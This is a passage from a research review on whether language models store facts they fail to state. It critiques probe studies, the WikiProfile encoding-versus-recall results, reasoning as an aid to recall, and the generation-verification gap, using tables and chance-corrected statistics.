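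The wording of the answers might also help the probe. All the right answers in its training set matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odder text, so the probe could learn to prefer tidy names. This would matter most when the model never produced the right answer, because that answer was then added from a database while all the wrong answers came from the model. The classifiers trained on text should have picked up any obvious difference in wording and didn't, but they may have missed a subtle one.

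*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows that this worry applies to probes that judge a model's own replies. A baseline using only ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat the probes. Rough methods of labelling answers also created signals that looked like knowledge and passed the usual check of testing the probe on other data.

The same paper also found some hidden knowledge in a more tightly controlled task, where an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge a claim about where it ends up. The wrong positions are right answers to other paths, so the model can't tell from the claim alone whether it is true. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the model's output. On paths too long for the model to follow, where the probe should find little, they scored 0.58 and 0.54. But the task tests a computation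 on information in the prompt, and a model might handle a fact stored in its parameters differently.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes another control, predicting one model's mistakes from a different model's hidden states. If this works as well as using the model's own hidden states, the probe may only be detecting features of the question that any model would represent, such as its topic. Gekhman and colleagues' ranking test avoids this particular problem because it only compares answers to the same question.

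The probe only scores answers that someone supplies, so even a perfect ranking doesn't show that the model can produce the right answer itself. To find an unknown spouse this way, a user would have to try every plausible name. A model's ability to recognise answers it can't produce may still be useful in training, but a probe doesn't show that a prompt could get the model to produce those answers.

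Finding information in a hidden state also does not show that the model uses it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second's accuracy was often above 90%. The hidden states thus carried evidence for the right option and a strong signal for the model's upcoming answer, and the two often differed.

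### False associations that look like facts

A probe might also respond to something that usually goes with a right answer but isn't the same as truth. Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago". A model can use that association to say correctly that he studied there, as Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, or to say wrongly that he was born there. (He did teach law in Chicago, but his degrees are from New York and Massachusetts, so even the paper's example of a fact seems to be a false association.)

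Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject. They blocked attention from the subject's name, the main route by which information about Obama reaches the point where the model answers. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated. If it changed them less, they called the error unassociated, and the model was probably just filling in a typical city. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

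The line between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary, because the cutoff is an average and some correct answers must fall below it. Those answers would count as unassociated if they were wrong. But the groups also differed on measures the sorting didn't use. The hidden states for the subject's name were about as strong in associated errors as in correct answers, and weaker in unassociated errors. Corrupting those states changed the output much more for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors.

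They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The figures are AUROCs for Llama:

| What the detector reads | Correct answers against associated errors | Correct answers against unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
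| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

These probes mostly detect whether the model is drawing on something it has stored about the subject. Such a probe can look like a good detector of truth if most of the errors in the test don't come from stored associations, as they wouldn't in a random selection of Llama's errors. But it will miss errors that come from a stored but false association.

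Still, the best probe's 0.69 is above chance, while the answer's probability, at 0.49, is at chance. The hidden states seem to hold a little information about truth that the model's confidence in its answer doesn't. The 0.49 is the bigger problem for the matching view, because a model that adjusted its level of detail to this kind of confidence would name Chicago as readily as it names a correct city.

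Training the model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions on which it would make an unassociated error, and it then refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it also refused 28% of questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had been answering correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish between these two groups. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for such questions to only 33%.

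Associated errors are most common on the subjects that models have stored the most about. Among the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, Llama gave correct answers 5% of the time, associated errors 1% and unassociated errors 94%. Among the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Pressing for an exact answer about a famous person can therefore bring out more true detail, but also more false detail that looks the same in the model's internal states.

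These results don't refute Gekhman and colleagues' finding, because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, using probes that read the model's state just before it answered. Gekhman and colleagues compared possible answers to the same question after the model had read each one. The state that leads a model to say "Chicago" could look like recall even if the model would rank "Honolulu" higher when shown both.

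But association might also help a probe rank answers. "Volvo Buses" shares a word with "Volvo B58", so a probe that favoured answers closely tied to the subject could rank it first even if the model stored no fact about who made the bus. To rule this out, a test would need wrong answers with equally strong ties to the subject, like Chicago for Obama. Some of the wrong answers sampled from the model, such as "BMW", meet this requirement, but Gekhman and colleagues didn't report results for them separately.

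### Probing for finer detail

These studies of stored facts all graded answers as right or wrong. None measured whether hidden states held a more specific true answer than the one the model gave. Gekhman and colleagues left out relations whose answers can be more or less specific, including a person's birthplace and a company's headquarters, because they are harder to grade. Cheang and colleagues' sample prompts ask for a city, which fixes how specific the answer should be.

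The Volvo question, which slipped through with correct answers at two levels of detail, gives a small hint. The probe favoured the more specific answer, "Volvo Buses", while the model's output favoured the broader "Volvo". But K counts both answers as correct and doesn't compare them, so the study can't show how often this happens.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured details of pictures that a model's answer left out. They showed three models that can read images scenes of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes on the hidden states could recover the sphere's size and material almost perfectly, along with the colours of other objects the question hadn't mentioned. They were less accurate about the sphere's position. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" alone carried little of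 this information, but a longer list of the model's most probable next tokens revealed much of the detail about the sphere.

So a coarse answer can come from a detailed internal state, at least when the detail is in the prompt. A similar test for stored facts would have to compare answers at each level of detail separately. For Obama's birthplace, a probe could rank Hawaii against other states, and Honolulu against other cities in Hawaii, such as Hilo. A model that had stored only the state would pass the first comparison but do no better than chance on the second, once the test controlled for Honolulu being the best-known city in Hawaii.

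## Facts a model can state in one context and not in another

Outside researchers can't run probes on most leading models because the companies keep the parameters private. Calderon and colleagues therefore looked for stored facts using outputs alone. They asked models for the same fact in several contexts to see whether a model that fails to state it in one can state it in another.

### Ten questions about each fact

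WikiProfile is a test with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test encoding by giving the model the article up to the words "along with bassist". Four more test knowledge without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two ask which band Paterson formed. In each pair, one question uses wording close to the article's and the other uses everyday language. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

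Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and checked them with a search engine. A fact was dropped if any question about it had more than one possible answer. Calderon and colleagues then reviewed 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. Otherwise, a model's wrong answer to a faulty question would look like failed recall.

They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, each with and without reasoning, the text a model generates before its answer. But they always tested encoding without reasoning, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts. The table shows results for six of the models as percentages of all facts.

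| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, though, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Every question made clear the kind of answer and level of detail needed, so the models failed even under some pressure to be specific. Partially correct answers and non-answers made up less than 5% of responses, so most failures were wrong answers rather than vague ones.

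Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves what it stores more than what it can recall. But their figures also suggest that larger models can recall a greater share of what they store. The four Gemma 3 models, from smallest to largest, recalled about 6%, 24%, 37% and 47% of the facts they had encoded. *LUMOS* also found that the gap between what models encode and what they express narrows as models get larger. It is unclear how far the gap has narrowed in the newest models, because a summary that Calderon and colleagues published in August 2026 still covers the same 13 models, all older than Gemini 4 Carbon.

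### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall was worst for facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed fifth but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth.

This weakens one argument for the fabrication view, that a model probably hasn't stored rare details. But the rare details here come from little-read Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in training data and other websites may copy. The result is weaker evidence about a birthday that appears only once on the web.

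The direction of a question also mattered. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Researchers call this the reversal curse and have often attributed it to a failure to store the link in both directions. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the forward questions and 74% of the reversed ones about facts it had encoded.

In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no longer harder. They were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have stored the link in both directions and that the difficulty is in recalling it.

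That may be right, but multiple choice also lets a model eliminate wrong options. In the paper's example, the reversed question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is "Friends Again". A model could rule out that option without having heard of Paterson.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split after fine-tuning on a specialised field. The model's score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. But those tests cover different facts, so this comparison can't show that the model still recognised the answers it had stopped giving.

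### A lower bar for encoding than for knowing

Passing either of the two encoding tasks is easier than passing all four knowledge questions, so the scoring rule alone would produce a gap. Suppose a model passes every task 90% of the time, with or without the article, and its results on different tasks are independent:

P(passes at least one of two) = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

P(passes all four) = 0.9⁴ = 66%

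This imaginary model does just as well without the article as with it, yet on WikiProfile it would look much like GPT-5.

Real results are not independent. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing success rates for the article-like and everyday wordings and found no significant difference. If the two wordings always succeed or fail together, the model has two chances to fail rather than four, and the 66% becomes 81%. But the tests don't show that they do, because two wordings can have the same success rate while failing on different facts.

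GPT-5 passed the forward questions on 82.9% of its encoded facts and the reversed questions on 74%, but it passed both on only about 65%, close to the 61% expected if the two results were independent. It therefore failed in both directions on only about 8% of its encoded facts. Most of the facts counted as "not recalled" are ones it could state without the article when asked in one of the two directions.

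The forward questions are the fairer comparison for someone who wants a specific answer, because they have the same answers as the encoding tasks. GPT-5 failed the forward questions on about 17% of encoded facts, which is half the headline figure but still a lot.

Calderon and colleagues checked several of their other choices. They required up to 99% of responses to be right instead of more than half, tried three ways of handling vague answers, and compared their grader with one based on GPT-5, which agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. The strongest models still encoded nearly everything and failed to recall much of it. None of these checks changed the rule that a fact counts as encoded with one success but as known only with four.

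### Whether the article lets a model guess

The text before the missing answer averages about 116 words, and a model might use it to guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling Gemini to reject easy completions, such as "South Africa" after a sentence placing an airline in Johannesburg. But the same instructions list "tennis player" as an excellent choice after the words "is a British professional", where only a few sports are likely.

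Gemma 3 1B completed only 14.3% of the facts, so the articles don't simply reveal the answers, but a model that small is also bad at guessing. A better check would be to give the leading models articles about events too recent for their training data and count how many blanks they fill correctly. In a related test, *LUMOS* compared facts that models of 7 and 13 billion parameters had seen in training with facts they hadn't. The gap between encoded and expressed knowledge appeared only for the facts they had seen. This supports failed recall in general, though it doesn't test WikiProfile's articles.

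*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents evidence that models store facts separately for different kinds of task. If so, a model could complete the sentence about Paterson without guessing and still lack the version of the fact it would need to answer a question. Pressing it for an exact answer would not help, because there would be nothing to retrieve.

If the model already holds the fact, the article probably helps by supplying cues that a demand for precision lacks, such as the names of the other band members. The experiment did not test insisting on an exact answer, but rewording the questions made no measurable difference, which gives little reason to expect that insistence alone would help much.

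### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning let models trained to use it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. With it, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between forward and reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

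Part of such a gain could be luck, because reasoning can make a model's responses more varied, which raises the chance that at least one of eight is right. But the models trained to reason also answered more questions correctly nearly every time, which variety can't explain. The Gemma models, which were not trained to reason and did so only because they were prompted to, gave at least one right answer to more questions but were consistently right on fewer.

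Naming a bassist takes no intermediate steps, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why it does, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models, with k as high as 100. It helped with simple questions about as much as with those that required several steps, which suggests that the models were recalling more rather than deducing more.

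One possible reason is extra computation, since each additional token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, which asks about the same four relations as *Inside-Out*, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

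With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on almost the same questions, so for a single answer, meaningless filler gave most of the benefit. A single "Let me think." scored lower than the repeated version, so reasoning mode alone does not explain the gain. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and in pass@k no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

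The content of the reasoning accounts for some of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but when allowed to reason, it listed the kings and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from reasoning like this, removed any that restated the question or gave its answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning turned off. The model then answered correctly when given the list of kings without the statement that Birendra was the tenth.

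On both sets of questions, these lists of related facts helped considerably more than filler of the same length. A list might still have mentioned the right answer in another context, so the researchers also tried removing every fact that contained it. The remaining facts helped less, but still more than the filler. The related facts seem to work like the article in WikiProfile, except that the model generates them itself.

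However, the model can get these facts wrong, and it answers correctly less often when it does. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with a search engine to check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of attempts with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of attempts with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of that difference probably comes from the questions, because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate with a false fact in the reasoning against the success rate without one, and the best-fit line for the SimpleQA Verified questions had a slope of 0.84. If that line passed through zero, a model that answered a question correctly in 50% of attempts without a false fact would answer it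 correctly in 42% of attempts with one.

Even this smaller effect is uncertain. Some of the success rates come from as few as ten attempts, and the random error in such small samples flattens the slope by itself. A false fact might also be a sign that recall was already going badly on that attempt, rather than the cause of the wrong answer.

Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct would raise expected accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But finding those attempts requires a search engine, which a user could use to look up the answer instead.

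### Right answers among the runners-up

A model can also give a wrong answer while ranking the right one just below it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also assigns a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer. They measure how often this happens with Hits@k, the share of questions for which a piece of the right answer is among the model's k most probable tokens.

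The scores are strikingly high. On popular subjects from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B answered only 9.8% of questions correctly, but its Hits@5 was 48.3% and its Hits@100 was 90.5%. (The main text gives a Hits@5 of 57.9%, which doesn't match the paper's own tables.)

The Hits@100 scores are too high to be a good measure of knowledge. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive letters with the right answer, which will often happen by chance among 100 tokens. Qwen2 1.5B, a small model, answered only 1.2% of the same questions correctly but had a Hits@100 of 75.3%. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by almost half from the most popular subjects to the least popular, while Hits@100 fell only from 90.5% to 87.1%. A fairer test would also score each question against the answer to a different question, to show how many hits come from chance.

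Tao and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to pressing a model for an answer. Their prompt had told the models to answer "unsure" if they didn't know. When a model answered "unsure", the researchers blocked that and similar tokens and had the model continue from the most probable remaining token. On popular DBpedia subjects, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral 7B.

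Some of the models, especially Llama 3 70B, could give right answers that they hadn't given at first. But more than half of Llama 3 8B's original responses were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. If the method forced an answer in all those cases, fewer than 8% of the forced answers were right.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models a more useful push by supplying the first token of the correct answer. They tested 16 open models on questions whose answers were at least two tokens long, so the model always had to produce the rest. Given that first token, each model corrected between a fifth and a half of its errors.

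Supplying the start of an answer helped only when it carried the right information. A random first token made every model less accurate. In tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening with no information about the answer made no difference. That last result is evidence against the idea that getting a model to commit to an answer is enough to bring out the right one.

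The right first token might itself give the answer away. Sok and colleagues point out that anyone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To separate guessing from knowledge, they took questions for which the right first token wasn't among the model's likely choices, and paired them by type of answer. They then gave the model both first tokens for each question, the question's own and its partner's, such as the start of "Paris" and the start of "London".

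Four models changed their answers about as readily when given the wrong start as when given the right one. But they continued the right start more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If a model always favored the right start when it had stored something relevant, and otherwise favored either start equally often, these figures would mean it had stored something relevant for about 20% to 33% of the questions.

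Choosing the first character of an answer helped the models little when the correct answer wasn't available to guide the choice. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 different first characters for each question and pick the answer it scored highest. Two-thirds of the questions had a correct answer among the candidates, yet accuracy hardly improved. The model was usually more confident in the right start than in most of the alternatives, but less confident in it than in the wrong start it would have chosen by default.

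## Recognising a correct answer without being able to produce it

A model may recognise a correct answer that it can't produce. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model recognises correct answers and how well it produces them. If models have this gap for facts, they could grade their own attempts at exact answers and learn from the grades.

### Checking a fact and checking a calculation

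In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is a different computation from finding it, and often an easier one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking for repeated digits. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models solve small sudokus and then judge their own solutions. Only 8.8% of the solutions from Alibaba's Qwen-2 72B were correct, but this rose to 25.8% after the researchers filtered them by the model's own judgement. Filtering did not improve the accuracy of the smaller Qwen-2 models.

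There is no such procedure for checking a stored fact. Nothing about the word "Honolulu" shows that Obama was born there, so without search or documents a model can check the answer only against what it has stored. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore treat the factual gap separately from the computational one, and suggest that the factual gap may come partly from the form of the answer. Checking a fact requires one choice between "true" and "false", while stating it requires producing the right token at every step.

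### Invented drugs and diseases

To control what the models had seen, Davidson and colleagues used 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They fine-tuned eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), on ten paraphrases of each fact. The training text contained no questions. During training, they asked each model to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right. They asked for each judgement in two ways, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a model would gain nothing by always saying yes.

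All eight models got better at verifying answers before they got better at generating them. For a while, a model could judge answers well above chance but almost never name the cure itself. This gap tended to close with more training, although it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

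The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to name the cures collapsed, while their ability to judge them fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. This fits the surfacing view, since the models kept traces of facts they no longer stated, and these could be detected by asking a different question.

In the last experiment, the researchers changed the answer in every paraphrase and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new answer and the old one when asked to judge them. The new sentences did not include a statement that the old answer was wrong, and real news often leaves this out too.

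The models accepted both answers, which suggests that they may judge partly by familiarity, since both had appeared in the training text. The wrong answers in the test don't rule this out. The ones described in the paper's appendix pair an invented drug with a real disease, such as Hoibalbali with malaria, because nobody can say whether an invented drug cures another invented disease. A model could reject Hoibalbali for malaria from what it already knew about malaria, and accept it for Blue Striped Axzazari because both names looked familiar. A harder test would include training text that states which invented drugs fail against which invented diseases, and then ask about those pairs.

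### How little a model needs to know to choose correctly

Recognition tests also require much less information than questions that ask for a name. Picking one of n equally likely candidates takes log₂ n bits, so choosing among four options takes 2 bits and naming one of 10,000 candidates takes about 13.

A model can appear to have a large generation-verification gap even if it never stored the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Obama could have been born in any of 10,000 cities, 500 of them in the United States, and that a model has stored only the country. It has log₂(10,000/500) = 4.3 of the 13.3 bits it needs to identify the city. It will always choose Honolulu over Nairobi, Jakarta and London, because Honolulu is the only US city on the list, but it will be right only once in 500 tries if asked to name the city without options.

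Researchers can correct recognition scores for lucky guesses. With m options:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Guessing then scores 0 on average and perfect accuracy scores 1. For yes-or-no judgements with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the formula becomes twice the accuracy minus 1. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options. The model that has stored only the country still gets a corrected score of 1 when the other options are foreign cities, but averages 0 when they are Chicago, Seattle and Boston. As with probes, the wrong options have to match the right one at every coarser level, such as the country.

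In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), small models that almost never recalled facts such as a book's author still preferred the right answer to a random wrong one at least 50% of the time. Such scores can easily mislead, because guessing between two options would give 50%, and a model can often rule out a random name without knowing the right one. The choice of options also limits what Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice results can show about reversed questions.

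One remedy is to vary the wrong answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives each of 1,929 trivia questions a plausible wrong answer, a clearly wrong one on the same topic and one from an unrelated field. Another remedy is to use many wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked a right answer above some 200 wrong ones, it needed about 7.7 bits of information to do so, which makes the result much stronger evidence than a correct choice among four.

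### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families. They couldn't control these models' training data, so they compared three kinds of facts that people write about with different frequency: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They kept the wrong answers close to the right ones by changing index values by up to 2%, scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20.

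For the events with the least coverage, the models could neither state the answer nor judge whether a given answer was correct. With more coverage they could judge an answer but not state it, and with the most coverage they could do both. Older events tended to fall in the earlier of these three stages, and lottery numbers did not fully reach the last stage in any year.

The table gives averages across the three kinds of fact, as percentages. The last column applies the correction for chance to the published averages.

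| Model | Stated the answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Average judgement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 | 34 |

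Davidson and colleagues define a correction for chance but don't apply it to the gaps they report in these comparisons, which are 28 points for GPT-5.4 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correction shrinks each gap to about 1 point. They also report a wider gap in smaller models, but after correction those models have almost no gap or a reversed one. An uncorrected gap widens whenever a model knows less, because the model's score for stating answers falls toward 0 while its score for judging them falls only toward 50.

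These averages can hide a gap for particular facts. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Its corrected judgement score of 68% is 18 points above the 50% for stating the score, a larger gap than the margins of error would explain.

Such a gap could be useful, for example, when two people disagree about the score of one of these games and one of them is right. If GPT-5.4 judges each score independently, it will accept only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. That is better than asking the model for the score, which gives the right one 50% of the time, but only because one of the two people already had the right score.

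The model could have shown this gap even if it had stored only roughly how many points each team scored, because that would let it reject many of the altered scores without being able to state the real one. Similarly, in a test on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The difference faded for songs five weeks away. Davidson and colleagues interpret this as old facts surviving an update, but a model that had stored only roughly when each song was popular would make the same mistakes.

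More reasoning did not help the models state more facts. GPT-5.4 scored 45% on this at both low and medium reasoning. At medium, it accepted more of the right answers (90% instead of 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones (61% instead of 64%). In one response, a model accepted the numbers given for a 2002 lottery draw by guessing how the test worked rather than remembering the draw. It reasoned that numbers in prompts like this are often accurate.

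### Studies that found no gap, or the opposite

Song and colleagues expected models to be no better at judging factual answers than at producing them, because they thought both depended on whether the model had learned the fact. They tested this on 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions. Each model gave 128 answers to every question and scored each one for correctness. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the high-scoring answers with that of all the answers. Among 21 models from six families, the largest gain was 0.8 points, and some models lost up to 2.3. On school mathematics problems, the same method raised the accuracy of several models by 5 to 8 points.

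Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap had already closed because the models had seen these facts often enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because even Qwen-2 72B answered only 41% of the questions correctly. The source of the wrong answers may matter more. Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own mistakes, which were already plausible to them, while Davidson and colleagues made their wrong answers by altering right ones. For these questions, Song and colleagues also report only one way of judging answers, the probability of the word "Correct", which had been unreliable for some models in mathematics.

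West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, found tasks in which models were better, relative to people, at producing answers than at recognising them. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. In 10 of the 13, at least one of the models did better than people at writing an answer but worse at choosing the right one from a list. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the other options were clearly wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

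This is compatible with models being better at recognising facts than producing them. A conversation can continue in many good ways, so a model needs little information to write a good reply and may need more to tell one from a subtly bad reply. A question about a birthplace has only one right city, so a model may need more information to produce the answer than to recognise it. West and colleagues also compared models with people, so a model could choose correctly more often than it wrote correctly and still show the paradox.

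In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 answer 905 trivia questions and then judge other models' answers. PaLM 2 accepted nearly everything. It accepted 89% of right answers to questions it had missed, but also 84% of wrong answers (262 of 313) to questions it had answered correctly, so the 89% is weak evidence that it recognised answers it couldn't produce. GPT-4 accepted 78% of right answers to questions it had missed and only 20% of wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. This is better evidence of recognition, though the 78% comes from just 45 answers.

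### Models judging their own answers

Much of this research follows *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Kadavath and colleagues had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions, then asked each model whether one of its own answers was true or false. Answers that a model rated more than 50% likely to be true were right more often than its answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. They concluded that models' ability to verify answers was improving faster than their ability to generate them.

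That seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' result because the two studies measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues compared answers across questions, so a model could do well just by spotting hard questions, as could a probe tested that way. After training, their largest model could predict from a trivia question alone whether it would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.86. Song and colleagues measured how much filtering improved the answers to each question and then averaged over questions, so spotting the hard ones was not enough. Spotting hard questions can help a model decide when to abstain, but it doesn't help the model find the right answer.

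Kadavath and colleagues also found two weaknesses that later studies confirmed or explained. Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging answers from smaller models. Their accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last of four options with "none of the above". The models seemed to be better at comparing options than at deciding whether any of them was right.

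### Learning to check without learning to answer

Even a model that learns to check answers perfectly may not learn to produce them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved this for a common way of using a language model as a grader, which scores an answer by how much training has changed its probability:

score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

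A model counts as a verifier if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one by at least some margin δ. Razin and colleagues showed that a model can meet this standard even if training multiplies its chance of giving a right answer by no more than e^(δ/β), where β is a positive constant. If that factor is 10 and the model used to give the right answer once in a billion tries, it can become a verifier while still giving the right answer no more than once in 100 million. This is possible because a verifier only has to score right answers sufficiently above wrong ones, which doesn't require the right answers to be probable.

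One experiment tested this with a small model on a routing puzzle, which involves visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. The model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but it never produced a valid route. The puzzle requires computation rather than recall of facts, and the theorem shows what can happen rather than what usually does. Still, the result means that training a model to recognise facts wouldn't necessarily teach it to recall them.

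### A training signal from the model itself

To turn recognition into recall, developers could have a model judge its own sampled answers and then train it on the ones it accepts. Suppose a share a of the samples is right, and the model accepts right answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f. Then:

share right after filtering = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

With GPT-5.4's figures for the basketball games (a = 50%, t = 80%, f = 12%), 87% of the accepted scores would be right. Training on them would favour true scores over equally specific false ones, without anyone having to look up the games. If the model accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, filtering does not raise the share of right answers.

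But the 12% comes from altered scores, and a model may be more likely to accept its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers without being told which model had written them. After accounting for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing each model's errors were, the models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. If GPT-5.4 accepted, say, 60% of its own wrong scores, only 57% of the scores it accepted would be right.

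Using another model as the judge can help. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and found that filtering helped least when models judged their own answers and most when the judge came from a different family. The gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in tasks that depend more on knowledge. But models from different companies also share errors. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same altered basketball score 17% of the time, more than twice as often as they would if their errors were unrelated.

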